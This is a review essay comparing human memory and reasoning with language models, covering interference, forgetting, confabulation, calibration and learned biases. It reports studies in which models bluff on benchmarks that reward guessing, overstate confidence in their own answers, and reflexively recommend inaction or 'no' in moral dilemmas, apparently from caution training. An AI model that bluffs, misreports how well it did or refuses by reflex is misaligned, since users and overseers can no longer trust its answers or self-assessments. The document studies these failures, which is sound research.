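Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard test of proactive interference for language models. A model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: valley". Each of 46 categories, or keys, receives between 3 and 400 different values, in mixed order. The model then has to give the latest value for every key. At the hardest level the stream has 18,400 entries, but the target is unambiguous because each answer is the last entry for its key.

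Accuracy fell roughly log-linearly, dropping by about the same amount each time the number of values doubled. For example, a model that starts at 100 per cent with 3 values and loses 14 percentage points per doubling would score 58 per cent at 24 values and 2 per cent at 384. The largest models declined more slowly and still did fairly well at 400 values, while all but one of the medium-sized models had fallen to zero.

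Most wrong answers were earlier values of the right key. At first these came from just before the latest value, but with more updates they came from further back. In a later version of the test by Chattaraj and Raj, 56 per cent of wrong answers about the latest value were earlier values of the same key, and fewer than 1 per cent appeared nowhere in the text. Like Oberauer's volunteers, the models mostly recalled items from the list but misplaced them. Wang and Sun did find more invented values at the highest levels of interference.

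Longer lists also mean longer texts, so Wang and Sun ran a control that kept the text the same length and changed only the number of keys the model had to report. Every key received 125 or 350 values. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time with two keys and less than 5 per cent of the time with 46. Text length and the number of outdated values per key stayed the same, so neither alone can explain the failure. The model seems to fail because it has to keep track of many keys at once, although reporting more keys also makes the answer longer, which may itself cause errors.

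Wang and Sun also made the values longer by joining several words together. With ten words per value, every model's accuracy fell below 40 per cent. They compare this with the human difficulty in remembering lists of long words, but the scoring may explain much of the drop, since one wrong word makes the whole answer count as wrong. A model that copies each word correctly 91 per cent of the time will get 39 per cent of ten-word values right.

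Telling the models to forget all earlier values of a key raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Many errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. Asking the models where the answer would be did not help. Their replies correctly placed it at the end, but they still gave outdated values. Wang and Sun got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the model appeared to have already answered the question, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

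Among 30 models, larger ones resisted interference better, but context window length made no measurable difference. Extending the window alone lets a model read more text without making it better at telling old entries from new ones.

### Whether people do better

Wang and Sun write that they compared the models with people on the same task and that human accuracy levels off as updates accumulate. But their article doesn't report the number of participants, the procedure or the human scores. *PI-LLM Bench*, the page where they publish the test, puts human accuracy above 99 per cent and refers readers to the article for details.

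A person's score would depend heavily on whether they could look back at the text. Someone who could scroll back through it could find the last entry for each key and get nearly all 46 right. Someone who heard the entries read aloud would have to keep 46 changing values in mind, more than ten times Cowan's limit, and would almost certainly fail.

As evidence for the human plateau, Wang and Sun cite *Updating of working memory* (Oberauer and Vockenberg, 2009). Oberauer and Vockenberg had people remember several letters or patterns in different positions and replaced them up to 20 times per trial. People updated faster when an item returned to its old position than when it appeared in a different one, so some trace of the old binding between item and position had survived. Even if recall stays level over 20 replacements of a few items, that is little evidence of how people would do with 400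 replacements of 46 items.

Other experiments give some reason to expect a plateau. According to *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?*, proactive interference in people builds up over four or five similar trials and comes mostly from the last three or four. It drops sharply when the material changes, for example from letters to words, because people can use the type of material to exclude earlier trials. *When Load is Low, Working Memory is Shielded From Long-Term Memory's Influence* reports that old material hardly interferes with working memory until the load exceeds working memory's capacity. This resembles Llama 4 Maverick's results, which were nearly perfect with two keys and very poor with 46.

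People are still prone to interference, however. Szmalec, Verbruggen and colleagues (2011), in *Control of interference during working memory updating*, found that continual updating keeps people from binding items firmly to their contexts, which makes interference more likely. Instructions to forget also work imperfectly. *Working Memory Capacity as a Determinant of Proactive Interference and Auditory Distraction* describes a task in which people read two blocks of words and have to remember only the second. If both blocks contain an animal, for example, people recall the second animal less well and sometimes give the first instead.

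In *M³Eval* (2026), people and models took the same test, in which they watched two videos and answered questions about one of them. People were right about 95 per cent of the time when the other video came first and 75 per cent when it came second. Most models scored poorly in both orders, usually because they gave details from the wrong video. So people also confuse similar material, but in this test they did so mainly when the competing material was newer.

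### Newer models

Chattaraj and Raj ran a test much like Wang and Sun's, with 46 keys and up to 300 values for each, but asked for the first value as well as the latest. As the number of values per key rose from 3 to 300, average accuracy fell from 94 to 3 per cent for the latest value and from 94 to 25 per cent for the first. Every model did better with first values, which is the reverse of what researchers usually find in people.

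The averages hide large differences. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models over the whole range, with each doubling weighted equally.

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 53% |
| o1 | 99% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 67% | under 1% |

Claude Opus 4.5, a current language model, largely avoids the failure. For o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the score on latest values is about what a model would get if it answered every question correctly with three values per key and none correctly with ten or more. Such a sudden drop does not look like interference building up, especially since o1 recalls first values almost without error. The model may have misread the question or reached a limit on the length of its output.

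Unlike Wang and Sun, Chattaraj and Raj found no significant link between a model's size and its resistance to proactive interference. But they had to estimate the sizes of commercial models, and they assigned 2.5 trillion weights each to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, although OpenAI sells the last two as smaller models. The role of size is therefore still uncertain. Both teams found that a longer context window does not help, so that finding is more secure. The newest models in the comparison came out in 2025, and later models may do better.

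### Why similar items compete

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, uses a step called attention to determine how much each part of the context contributes to the next word. It gives every earlier item a score for relevance and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of item *i* = exp(score of *i*) / sum of exp(score) over all items

*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) points out that outdated entries never leave this sum. Suppose exp(score) is 20 for the current value and 1 for each outdated one.

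| Outdated values | Share of the current value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91% |
| 9 | 69% |
| 99 | 17% |
| 399 | 5% |

The current value loses most of its share even though its score never changes. To keep a 91 per cent share against 399 outdated values, it would need almost 4,000 times the weight of each one. Real models repeat this step many times and can learn to separate old values from new ones more sharply, so the table shows only the source of the interference.

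*When Context Changes* (2026) draws an analogy between these failures and theories of human recall, but disclaims any common biological mechanism. In one of these theories, published by Jeroen Raaijmakers and Richard Shiffrin in 1981, the chance that a cue retrieves a particular memory is the strength of the link between them divided by the total strength of the cue's links to all memories. This is the same kind of ratio as in attention, and it falls in the same way when a cue is linked to many memories. Because both the problem and the proposed procedure match, interference is a good candidate for a shared cause.

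Human memories fade, and people can exclude a whole batch of them when the material changes, but old text in a context window remains as legible as new text. People are therefore better at forgetting in cases like this, where it is useful.

Xie tried to give a network something similar with SleepGate, a system that marks entries that newer ones have replaced and lowers their share of attention. A tiny transformer with 793,000 weights gave the latest value correctly 97 per cent of the time after ten updates when it used SleepGate, while versions without it stayed below 18 per cent. Ordinary language models handle ten updates much better than those versions did, so the experiment shows only that a network can learn to disregard outdated entries. It is unknown whether the method would help a large model.

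How a model's weights are stored can also affect interference. Many users compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper computers. *Compress and Forget* (2026) tested compressed models on facts that changed up to 96 times, such as a person's mood or a stock price, and reported that compression makes proactive interference worse.

### One set of features for many objects

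Steven Frankland, Taylor Webb and Jonathan Cohen proposed in 2021 that capacity limits result from a flexible way of representing the world. Suppose a system has to represent objects that come in ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes. It could use a separate unit for each of the 1,000 combinations, or 30 units, one for each colour, shape and size. With the 30 units, it can represent a small green pyramid even if it has never encountered one, because it already has units for small, green and pyramid.

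A system that reuses the same feature units for different objects has difficulty representing several objects at once. A red cube and a blue sphere activate the units for red, blue, cube and sphere, and so do a blue cube and a red sphere. The activity therefore doesn't show which colour belongs to which shape, a difficulty called the binding problem. There are 2 ways to pair the colours with the shapes for two objects, 24 for four objects and 720 for six.

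People make this kind of mistake when they see several objects only briefly. They may report the colour of one object with the shape of another. People can avoid these mistakes by attending to one object at a time. On this account, people can deal with only a few things at once because those things share features and interfere with each other.

Vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, make similar mistakes. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives the example of a model that accepts "three apples" as a description of a picture with two. Such models also have trouble telling a picture of a dog chasing a cat from one of a cat chasing a dog. In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested models on scenes with several objects and concluded that the binding problem could explain all the failures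 they found. They reason that a model with a separate unit for every combination of features would not mix up its objects, so a model that mixes them up must be reusing features.

This inference is weaker than it looks, because a model could also miscount apples for other reasons, such as a blurred image or too few counting examples in training. Examining the model's internal activity is a better test. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) compares the internal activity of one such model, Qwen2.5-VL, with the activity expected under each way of representing objects. The results favour the explanation that Frankland and colleagues gave for people.

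The models probably did not learn this failing from human text, since people who caption pictures rarely give the cube's colour to the sphere. A shared cause is the most plausible explanation, though researchers have not established the mechanism in either people or models. If it is correct, artificial systems face the same limit as people. A designer could give every combination its own unit, but as Campbell and colleagues note, the model would then handle new combinations badly. They suggest letting models examine objects one at a time, as people do, which would ease the memory limit but take longer.

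### When new learning erases old

A network stores all its lasting knowledge in the same weights, so training on new material can overwrite old knowledge. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two inputs and two weights can forget an old lesson when it learns a new one. Its output is the first input times *w*₁ plus the second input times *w*₂. It first learns to answer 1 when both inputs are 1, and training raises both weights from 0 to 0.5. It then learns to answer 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged. The network now gets the second lesson right but answers 0.5 instead of 1 on the first. It had the capacity for both lessons, since weights of 0 and 1 satisfy them, but training on the second lesson alone adjusts the weights only to reduce the error on that lesson.

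People forget more gradually than simple neural networks do under similar conditions. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that kept the first word of each pair but changed the other. After 20 rounds on the second list, people still remembered about half of the first. When Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a simple network this kind of task in 1989, it lost nearly all of the first list long before it had mastered the second.

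In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly explained the difference by proposing that the brain has complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly. The cortex learns slowly, and the hippocampus repeatedly replays recent experiences to it, mixed with older ones. Xie writes that much of this replay happens during deep sleep, and cites evidence that sleep makes recent memories less vulnerable to interference.

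Mixing old and new also helps the network with two weights. If training alternates between the two lessons, its answer to the first improves from 0.5 to 0.75, then 0.875, and approaches 1, while its answer to the second stays right. Machine-learning researchers do the same when they add old examples to new training data. Some also have the network generate imitations of its old examples and train on those in "sleep" phases.

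Another method, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, protects the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It adds a penalty for changing each weight, in proportion to its importance:

penalty = Σ importance of weight *i* × (new value of *i* − old value of *i*)²

In the small network, both weights mattered equally for the first lesson. If each has an importance of 1, *w*₁ settles at 0.25, and the network outputs 0.75 where it should output 1 and 0.25 where it should output 0. The penalty reduces forgetting but misses the perfect solution, which requires one weight to fall and the other to rise. Replay finds that solution because it keeps training the network on the old lesson itself.

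A system that stores many things in the same connections loses old knowledge if those connections change too easily, and cannot learn if they hardly change. Brains and neural networks share this problem, but brains have the better solution so far. Developers of commercial language models in 2025 and 2026 have mostly avoided continual learning, which means learning new things in sequence without losing old ones. They fix the weights when they release a model, supply newer facts through the context, and train or retrain on large mixtures of old and new material. They can also keep a copy of the old weights, which makes a model's forgetting reversible in a way that a person's is not. Separately, long training can leave a network less able to learn anything new.

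### Notes and look-up tools

People make up for a small working memory by writing things down, and this works for machines too. A few lines of code would solve Wang and Sun's test by storing one value for each key and overwriting it at every update. After 18,400 entries, the program would hold only the 46 right answers. A language model that can run code could write this program itself. The method works because each update erases the old value, which would remain in a context window or a nurse's running list of blood-pressure readings.

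Many chatbots instead use retrieval, in which a program searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the context. Xie notes that such systems add memory without dealing with interference among the items already in the context. Retrieval can still reduce interference. If a search returns five of a patient's 400 readings, including the current one, that reading competes with four others instead of 399, and its share in the attention example would rise from 5 to 83 per cent. But all 400 readings resemble the question about equally well, so a search that ignores dates will probably miss the current one.

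Notes also help only when the person or model consults them. A person who confidently remembers an old address has no reason to open the address book. Models seldom give any sign of doubt either, and in Chattaraj and Raj's tests more than 97 per cent of wrong answers came with no sign of uncertainty. Developers can require a model to check its notes before every answer, but this takes extra time and computation even when the model would have been right without checking.

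## Confabulation and overconfidence

A person who cannot remember yesterday may admit it, or may describe events that never happened and believe the account. Psychiatrists call the second response confabulation. Language models also produce plausible falsehoods, which developers usually call hallucinations. De Boer and colleagues prefer "confabulation" for these too, because a hallucination is a false perception and a chatbot that makes up a book title has not perceived anything.

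### How people fill gaps in memory

Confabulation is most common in people with severe memory problems, such as dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking and a lack of vitamin B1. The invented memories usually fit the person's life. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a 58-year-old woman who insisted on leaving hospital to feed her baby. She was remembering a real baby, but her child was by then over 30.

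Healthy people also rebuild their memories from general knowledge, and the wording of a question can influence what they remember. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident. They asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the verb "hit". A week later, 32 per cent of the first group and 14 per cent of the second said they had seen broken glass, though there was none in the film.

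People catch many such errors through source monitoring, which means working out whether they saw something, heard about it or only imagined it. De Boer and colleagues also describe an "editor" in the mind that compares a retrieved memory with other memories, with what the person has already said and with the task at hand. Confabulation occurs when these checks fail, as they sometimes do in healthy people too. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know the story is about Noah.

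### What language models lack

Chatbots tend to confabulate under similar conditions. De Boer and colleagues list missing information, vague questions and questions with a false premise, such as a request to explain why vaccines cause autism. They don't count it as confabulation when a model repeats an error from its training text, because the model is then misinformed.

The mechanisms differ, however. The woman in the hospital had memories of her own life and a damaged system for checking them, while a language model has no such memories. It produces true and false statements by the same process of predicting probable words, so it can invent things even when every part of it is working normally. It also can't reliably track where a fact came from. Some chatbots partly make up for this by searching for documents and citing them.

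People and models both fill gaps because they have to act on incomplete evidence, and filling in what is usual normally works. A confabulating patient differs from a healthy person in failing to check what was filled in. An ordinary language model resembles the patient in this respect only because its designers gave it little to check with.

### Text from silence

Speech recognisers sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke. De Boer and colleagues compare this with hearing voices, which is more likely when sounds are faint or unclear. They cite a study of adults with hearing impairment in which each decibel of hearing loss multiplied the odds of auditory hallucinations by 1.02. At that rate, a loss of 30 decibels raises the odds by about 80 per cent.

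Bayes' theorem shows why weak signals are risky. The less informative a signal is, the more the conclusion depends on prior expectations. Suppose an indistinct sound is three times as likely if someone has called a listener's name as if nobody has. A listener who beforehand put the probability of a call at 1 per cent should raise it to about 3 per cent, while one who started at 50 per cent should raise it to 75 per cent.

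*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence about machines. The researchers ran 13,140 short recordings of interviews through Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, twice in the spring of 2023. Some speakers had aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. In 187 recordings, or 1.4 per cent, the researchers found passages that differed between the two runs and that nobody had spoken. After a speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, for example, one transcript continued with a recipe that used a mixing bowl and the other with one that used an egg wash.

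Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38 per cent contained something the researchers classed as explicitly harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19 per cent; made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13 per cent; and false authority in 8 per cent. False authority included web links and phrases such as "Thank you for watching!"

De Boer and colleagues compare the 38 per cent with the threats and insults that people who hear voices often report. But only the 19 per cent is close to an abusive voice, and thanking an audience has little in common with one. Most of the inventions were not harmful in any of these ways, and harmful ones appeared in only about 1 in 220 transcripts.

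De Boer and colleagues trace the content of Whisper's invented text to patterns in its training data. In people, one proposed cause of hallucinated speech is a fault in the signals that normally mark inner speech as one's own, so that a thought seems to come from someone else. Whisper has no inner speech to mislabel, so the resemblance in content is superficial. But both people and Whisper are more likely to err when the input is weak, plausibly for the same reason. Whisper invented text in 1.7 per cent of the recordings of people with aphasia, which were on average 41 per cent silence or noise, and in 1.2 per cent of the recordings of other speakers, which were on average 15 per cent silence or noise.

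An update in late 2023 probably fixed much of the problem, since the transcripts of only 12 of the 187 recordings still contained invented text that December. Five rival companies' systems invented nothing on the same recordings, but Koenecke and colleagues had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them. The rival systems may have failed on others, so the comparison doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

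Later tests used clips with no speech, so any text was invented. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four other recognisers produced text for between 25 and 36 per cent of such clips. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40 per cent for large-v3, a version of Whisper. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 87 per cent for the same version on a different set of clips in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. These rates are a poor guide to how often recognisers invent text in ordinary recordings, which mostly contain speech.

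Aparin and colleagues reduced Whisper's rate of invented text from 87 per cent to 27 by adjusting its internal activity, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. This was possible because the activity already differed between clips that led to inventions and clips that did not. That difference could have served as a check, but it was not used well in Whisper's normal output.

### Facts without a pattern

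In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn to spell because spelling mostly follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern that would let it work out one person's from other people's.

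Kalai and colleagues prove a link between producing true statements and recognising them. Any language model can serve as a judge of statements, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. If it judges badly, it must also produce errors:

rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of wrong judgements

The rule is approximate and holds when there are far more possible false statements than true ones and the model's probabilities match its training text overall. For birthdays that never appeared in training, a judge can do no better than chance. It will be wrong close to 50 per cent of the time, so the rule implies that nearly every date the model produces will be false.

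Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how often such questions come up. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. That share, 20 per cent, is an estimate of the chance that the next birthday in similar text will be one the model has never encountered. If the model names a date anyway, it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that has just been trained on text to be wrong about at least 20 per cent of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had already reached this result for models that never say "I don't know".

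Kalai and colleagues argue that invention is inevitable only at this stage, before developers train the model further. A program with a list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never invent anything. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), by contrast, argues that some rate of invention is guaranteed. But the program avoids invention only by declining almost every question, so the practical question is how many questions a useful model may decline.

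### When guessing pays

Later training could teach a model to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests of language models reward guessing. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −*k*. If the probability of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*k*) = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Answering is worthwhile when the expected score is above 0, or when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With no penalty, *k* is 0 and any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75 per cent.

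The table compares two models on a test of 100 questions. Both know 60 answers and have a 10 per cent chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| Penalty *k* | Confidence needed to answer | Score if it declines 40 questions | Average score if it guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0% | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | above 50% | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | above 75% | 60 | −44 |

Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit. They propose that each question state the confidence required and the matching penalty. (Their article gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 per cent, but their own formula gives 3.)

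Students face the same incentive. On older versions of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, students lost a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This puts the threshold for guessing at 20 per cent, the same as the chance of a blind guess being right, so a student who could rule out even one option did better on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that people also learn outside school, where a made-up birthday soon causes embarrassment, while developers evaluate models mainly with exams. The incentive encourages both to bluff, although a student may do so deliberately and a model may simply have learned the habit in training.

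### Objections to the guessing account

A developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training, whatever the public tests reward. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that declines to answer will then rank below one that guesses. This is a plausible motive, but their evidence for it is a survey of tests, and they did not compare a model trained with penalties to one trained without. They also reproduce OpenAI's finding that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This suggests that the later training weakened the match, but it doesn't show that test scores were the reason. Human raters may instead have preferred confident answers, in which case the model would have learned overconfidence from their approval.

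A penalty also helps only if the model can identify which of its answers are doubtful. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) describes conflicting findings on whether models can do this, and attributes the conflict partly to differences in method. Some researchers ask the model how sure it is, while others infer its confidence from measures such as the probabilities it assigns to words.

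Models also give false answers that don't involve rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts instead of 1, though the word was in the question. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because models receive text as tokens of several letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Measuring overconfidence

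A person or a model is well calibrated if, of all the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent are right, and likewise for every other level of confidence. The simplest measure of a departure from this is:

overconfidence = average confidence − share of answers that are right

Subtracting accuracy from average confidence can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 70 per cent of them right, then gives 50 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 80 per cent right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75 per cent, so its overconfidence is zero, even though its confidence is off by 20 points at each level. Researchers also calculate the expected calibration error, which averages the size of the gap at each level and here comes to 20 points.

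In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. In one set, the models had to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. The researchers could adjust the difficulty by changing how close the guess had to be.

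| Required accuracy | Average stated confidence | Actual chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

People show this pattern too. They are overconfident about hard questions and underconfident about easy ones, which psychologists have called the hard–easy effect since the 1970s. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise. Anyone who can judge their own accuracy only roughly will adjust their confidence too little when the difficulty changes. Between the hardest and easiest guesses in the table, the models' chance of being right rose by 82 points, but their confidence rose by only 46. The explanation can apply to both people and machines, so noise is a good candidate for a shared cause.

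The models also tended to give round numbers, as people do. Models not sold as reasoning models gave a multiple of 5 per cent in 91 per cent of their answers about age at death, a tendency they probably learned from human writing. Reasoning models did so in 61 per cent and were much better calibrated on these questions, with an average confidence of 53.5 per cent and a score of 54.2. So newer chatbots may not share the overconfidence of older ones.

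### People and models on the same questions

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), people and five models answered yes-or-no questions that a program had generated, so the models were unlikely to have learned the answers. People were right 66 per cent of the time and thought they were right 70 per cent of the time, so they were overconfident by 4 points. The models were overconfident by amounts ranging from about 20 points for OpenAI's o1 to about 60 for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as people but much more overconfident.

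People and the models differed mainly on answers they were less sure of. When people were completely sure, they were right only 81 per cent of the time, much like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. For each 10-point drop in confidence, people's accuracy fell by about 5 points, while that of GPT-4o and o1 fell by about 25. At that rate, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time when completely sure would be right only 55 per cent of the time when 90 per cent sure.

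Across questions, the models' confidence also had almost no correlation with people's (0.08), so the models had evidently not learned which questions people find hard. They may still have learned a generally confident tone from human text, or from raters who liked it.

People can pick up a model's overconfidence. When Sun and colleagues showed people a model's answer and let them revise their own, accuracy rose by about 6 or 7 points, but confidence rose by more. People's overconfidence grew by 4 points, or by nearly 8 if they also saw how confident the model was.

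Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes research in which Trent Cash and colleagues asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after a task. Afterwards, people typically moved their estimates closer to their real scores, while the models tended, if anything, to become more overconfident. In the most extreme case, Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, got fewer than 1 right on average, and then estimated that it had got more than 14.

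Models are not always more overconfident than people. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024) reported early results from the same project, in which ChatGPT was well calibrated when it predicted the winners of American football games and people were slightly underconfident.

A model's stated confidence also depends partly on how researchers ask for it. When a question has four options and only one is right, the confidence in all four should add up to 100 per cent. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), the total was between 135 and 243 per cent when the answers appeared to come from the user, and between 198 and 315 per cent when they appeared to be the model's own. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that asking for the confidence rating separately from the answer reduced overconfidence and made models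 respond to difficulty more as people do. The Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests that models may fail both to detect uncertainty and to communicate it.

### Asking more than once

In cognitive behavioural therapy, people who hear voices learn to ask whether what they hear makes sense and whether others hear it too. De Boer and colleagues propose similar checks for machines, such as having one model criticise another's answer or measuring how much a model's answers vary. A measure called semantic entropy does this by asking the same question several times and grouping answers that mean the same thing:

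entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. If all the answers agree, the entropy is 0. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays, so each has a share of one third and the entropy is about 1.6, a clear sign that the model is guessing.

The check works because a model that lacks a fact often invents a different answer each time. The check misses any invention that the model repeats. Koenecke and colleagues found Whisper's inventions by comparing two runs, so they would have missed any that appeared in both, and they think their figure of 1.4 per cent is probably too low.

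## Biases that language models learn from people

Asking a model the same question several times is unlikely to expose a mistake it learned from people, because it will probably make that mistake every time.

A language model can pick up a human failing without facing the difficulty that causes it in people. Suppose people who write about house prices usually give estimates close to a figure they have just mentioned. A model that learns to predict their writing will do the same, even if it has enough time to work out a better estimate. Training on human approval can have a similar effect, for example when raters slightly overvalue cautious advice.

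*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) identifies both of these sources of bias and a third that does not come from people. A transformer processes each word using only the words up to that point, so its answer can depend on the order of the options, whatever text it learned from.

Human writing also records human behaviour unevenly. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns in their training text. A mistake that many people make but few write down is therefore hard to learn. If a mistake appears in print mainly where someone corrects it, the model may learn the correction instead.

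### Framing, inaction and believable conclusions

Framing is the effect of wording on a choice. For example, a patient may prefer a surgeon with an 83 per cent success rate to one with an 11 per cent mortality rate, even though the first surgeon loses 17 patients in 100.

Omission bias is a preference for harm that comes from doing nothing over harm that comes from acting. Someone with this bias may refuse to pull a lever that would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

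The content of an argument can also influence how people judge its logic. They tend to accept "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", but reject the same argument when "dogs" replaces "roses". *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues that found similar effects in language models. The models may have learned this from people, but considering the conclusion when judging an argument is also sensible. A valid argument from true premises never has a false conclusion, so a reasoner who is unsure of the logic does well to ask whether the conclusion is plausible. People and models could both have come to rely on plausibility for that reason.

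### How often models give biased answers

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these tests in *The Bias is in the Details*. With the help of psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios for eight biases, filled in the details of each in 25 ways, and presented every version with five levels of background information. They gave the resulting 27,500 prompts to 45 models, some of them at several temperature settings, and collected almost 2.9 million answers. Between 17.8 and 57.3 per cent of the answers fitted the bias being tested, depending on the conditions.

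More background information reduced most of the biases, by up to 14.9 per cent, but increased the tendency to blame a person's behaviour on their character rather than their situation, by up to 8.8 per cent. Models with more than 32 billion weights tended to be less biased. The size of this effect is unclear, because Knipper and colleagues report in one place that larger models reduced bias in 39.5 per cent of cases and in another that they reduced it by up to 39.5 per cent.

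The overall rates are hard to interpret, partly because a model that chose between the two surgeons at random would give the biased answer half the time. Some answers that count as biased are also defensible. In one example, a player can take 100 coins or accept a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of winning 200 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 50. Knipper and colleagues treat taking the 100 coins as a bias because the gamble is worth 150 on average, but a player who can't afford to lose 50 might reasonably take them.

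Huang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by asking each question twice, with and without the feature that should trigger the bias. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, all models from 2024. On questions about judgement biases, such as anchoring and the reluctance to abandon a failing investment, the trigger moved the average answer by only 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. The order of the options mattered far more. In 30 to 66 per cent of comparisons between two texts, the models' choice depended on which text came first. On opinion questions they picked the first option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 37 per cent expected by chance.

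Human psychology is therefore least needed to explain the strongest biases in this test. Warning the models about these biases greatly reduced their preference for the first option, but similar warnings made their answers to judgement questions slightly worse.

Huang and colleagues also looked inside Llama and Qwen for patterns of activity that accompanied biased answers. Subtracting these patterns reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 per cent, but for judgement questions it also lowered Qwen's scores on some unrelated tests by up to 19 points. The two models' patterns had almost nothing in common, so similar biases evidently don't require similar internal activity. This is one more reason not to infer that a model produces an answer the way a person would just because the answer looks human.

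### Moral advice

Some biases appear more strongly in models than in people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. The experiments used 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and 9 situations in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group (described in Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the dilemmas, the models were more likely than people to recommend doing nothing, even when acting would help more people.

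This need not be an error, since some philosophers hold that causing harm really is worse than allowing it. But the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. If a model answers "no" both when someone asks whether to report an employer and when they ask whether to keep quiet, its answers contradict each other and can't both be good advice. Cheung and colleagues found the same tendencies in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and 474 people, and again with everyday conflicts from an internet forum. The people in these experiments showed no comparable preference for "no".

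People don't have the preference for "no", so the models can't have learned it from them. It may be a by-product of training chatbots to be careful. Omission bias does occur in people, so the models could have learned it from them and then exaggerated it.

Newer or differently trained models may behave differently. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested two OpenAI models on the trolley problem, asking each 1,000 times whether to pull the lever, killing one person to save five. GPT-4o said yes in 41.5 per cent of its answers, and the reasoning model o1-mini in 99.2 per cent. When saving the five required pushing a man off a footbridge, GPT-4o never said yes, and o1-mini did so 40.1 per cent of the time.

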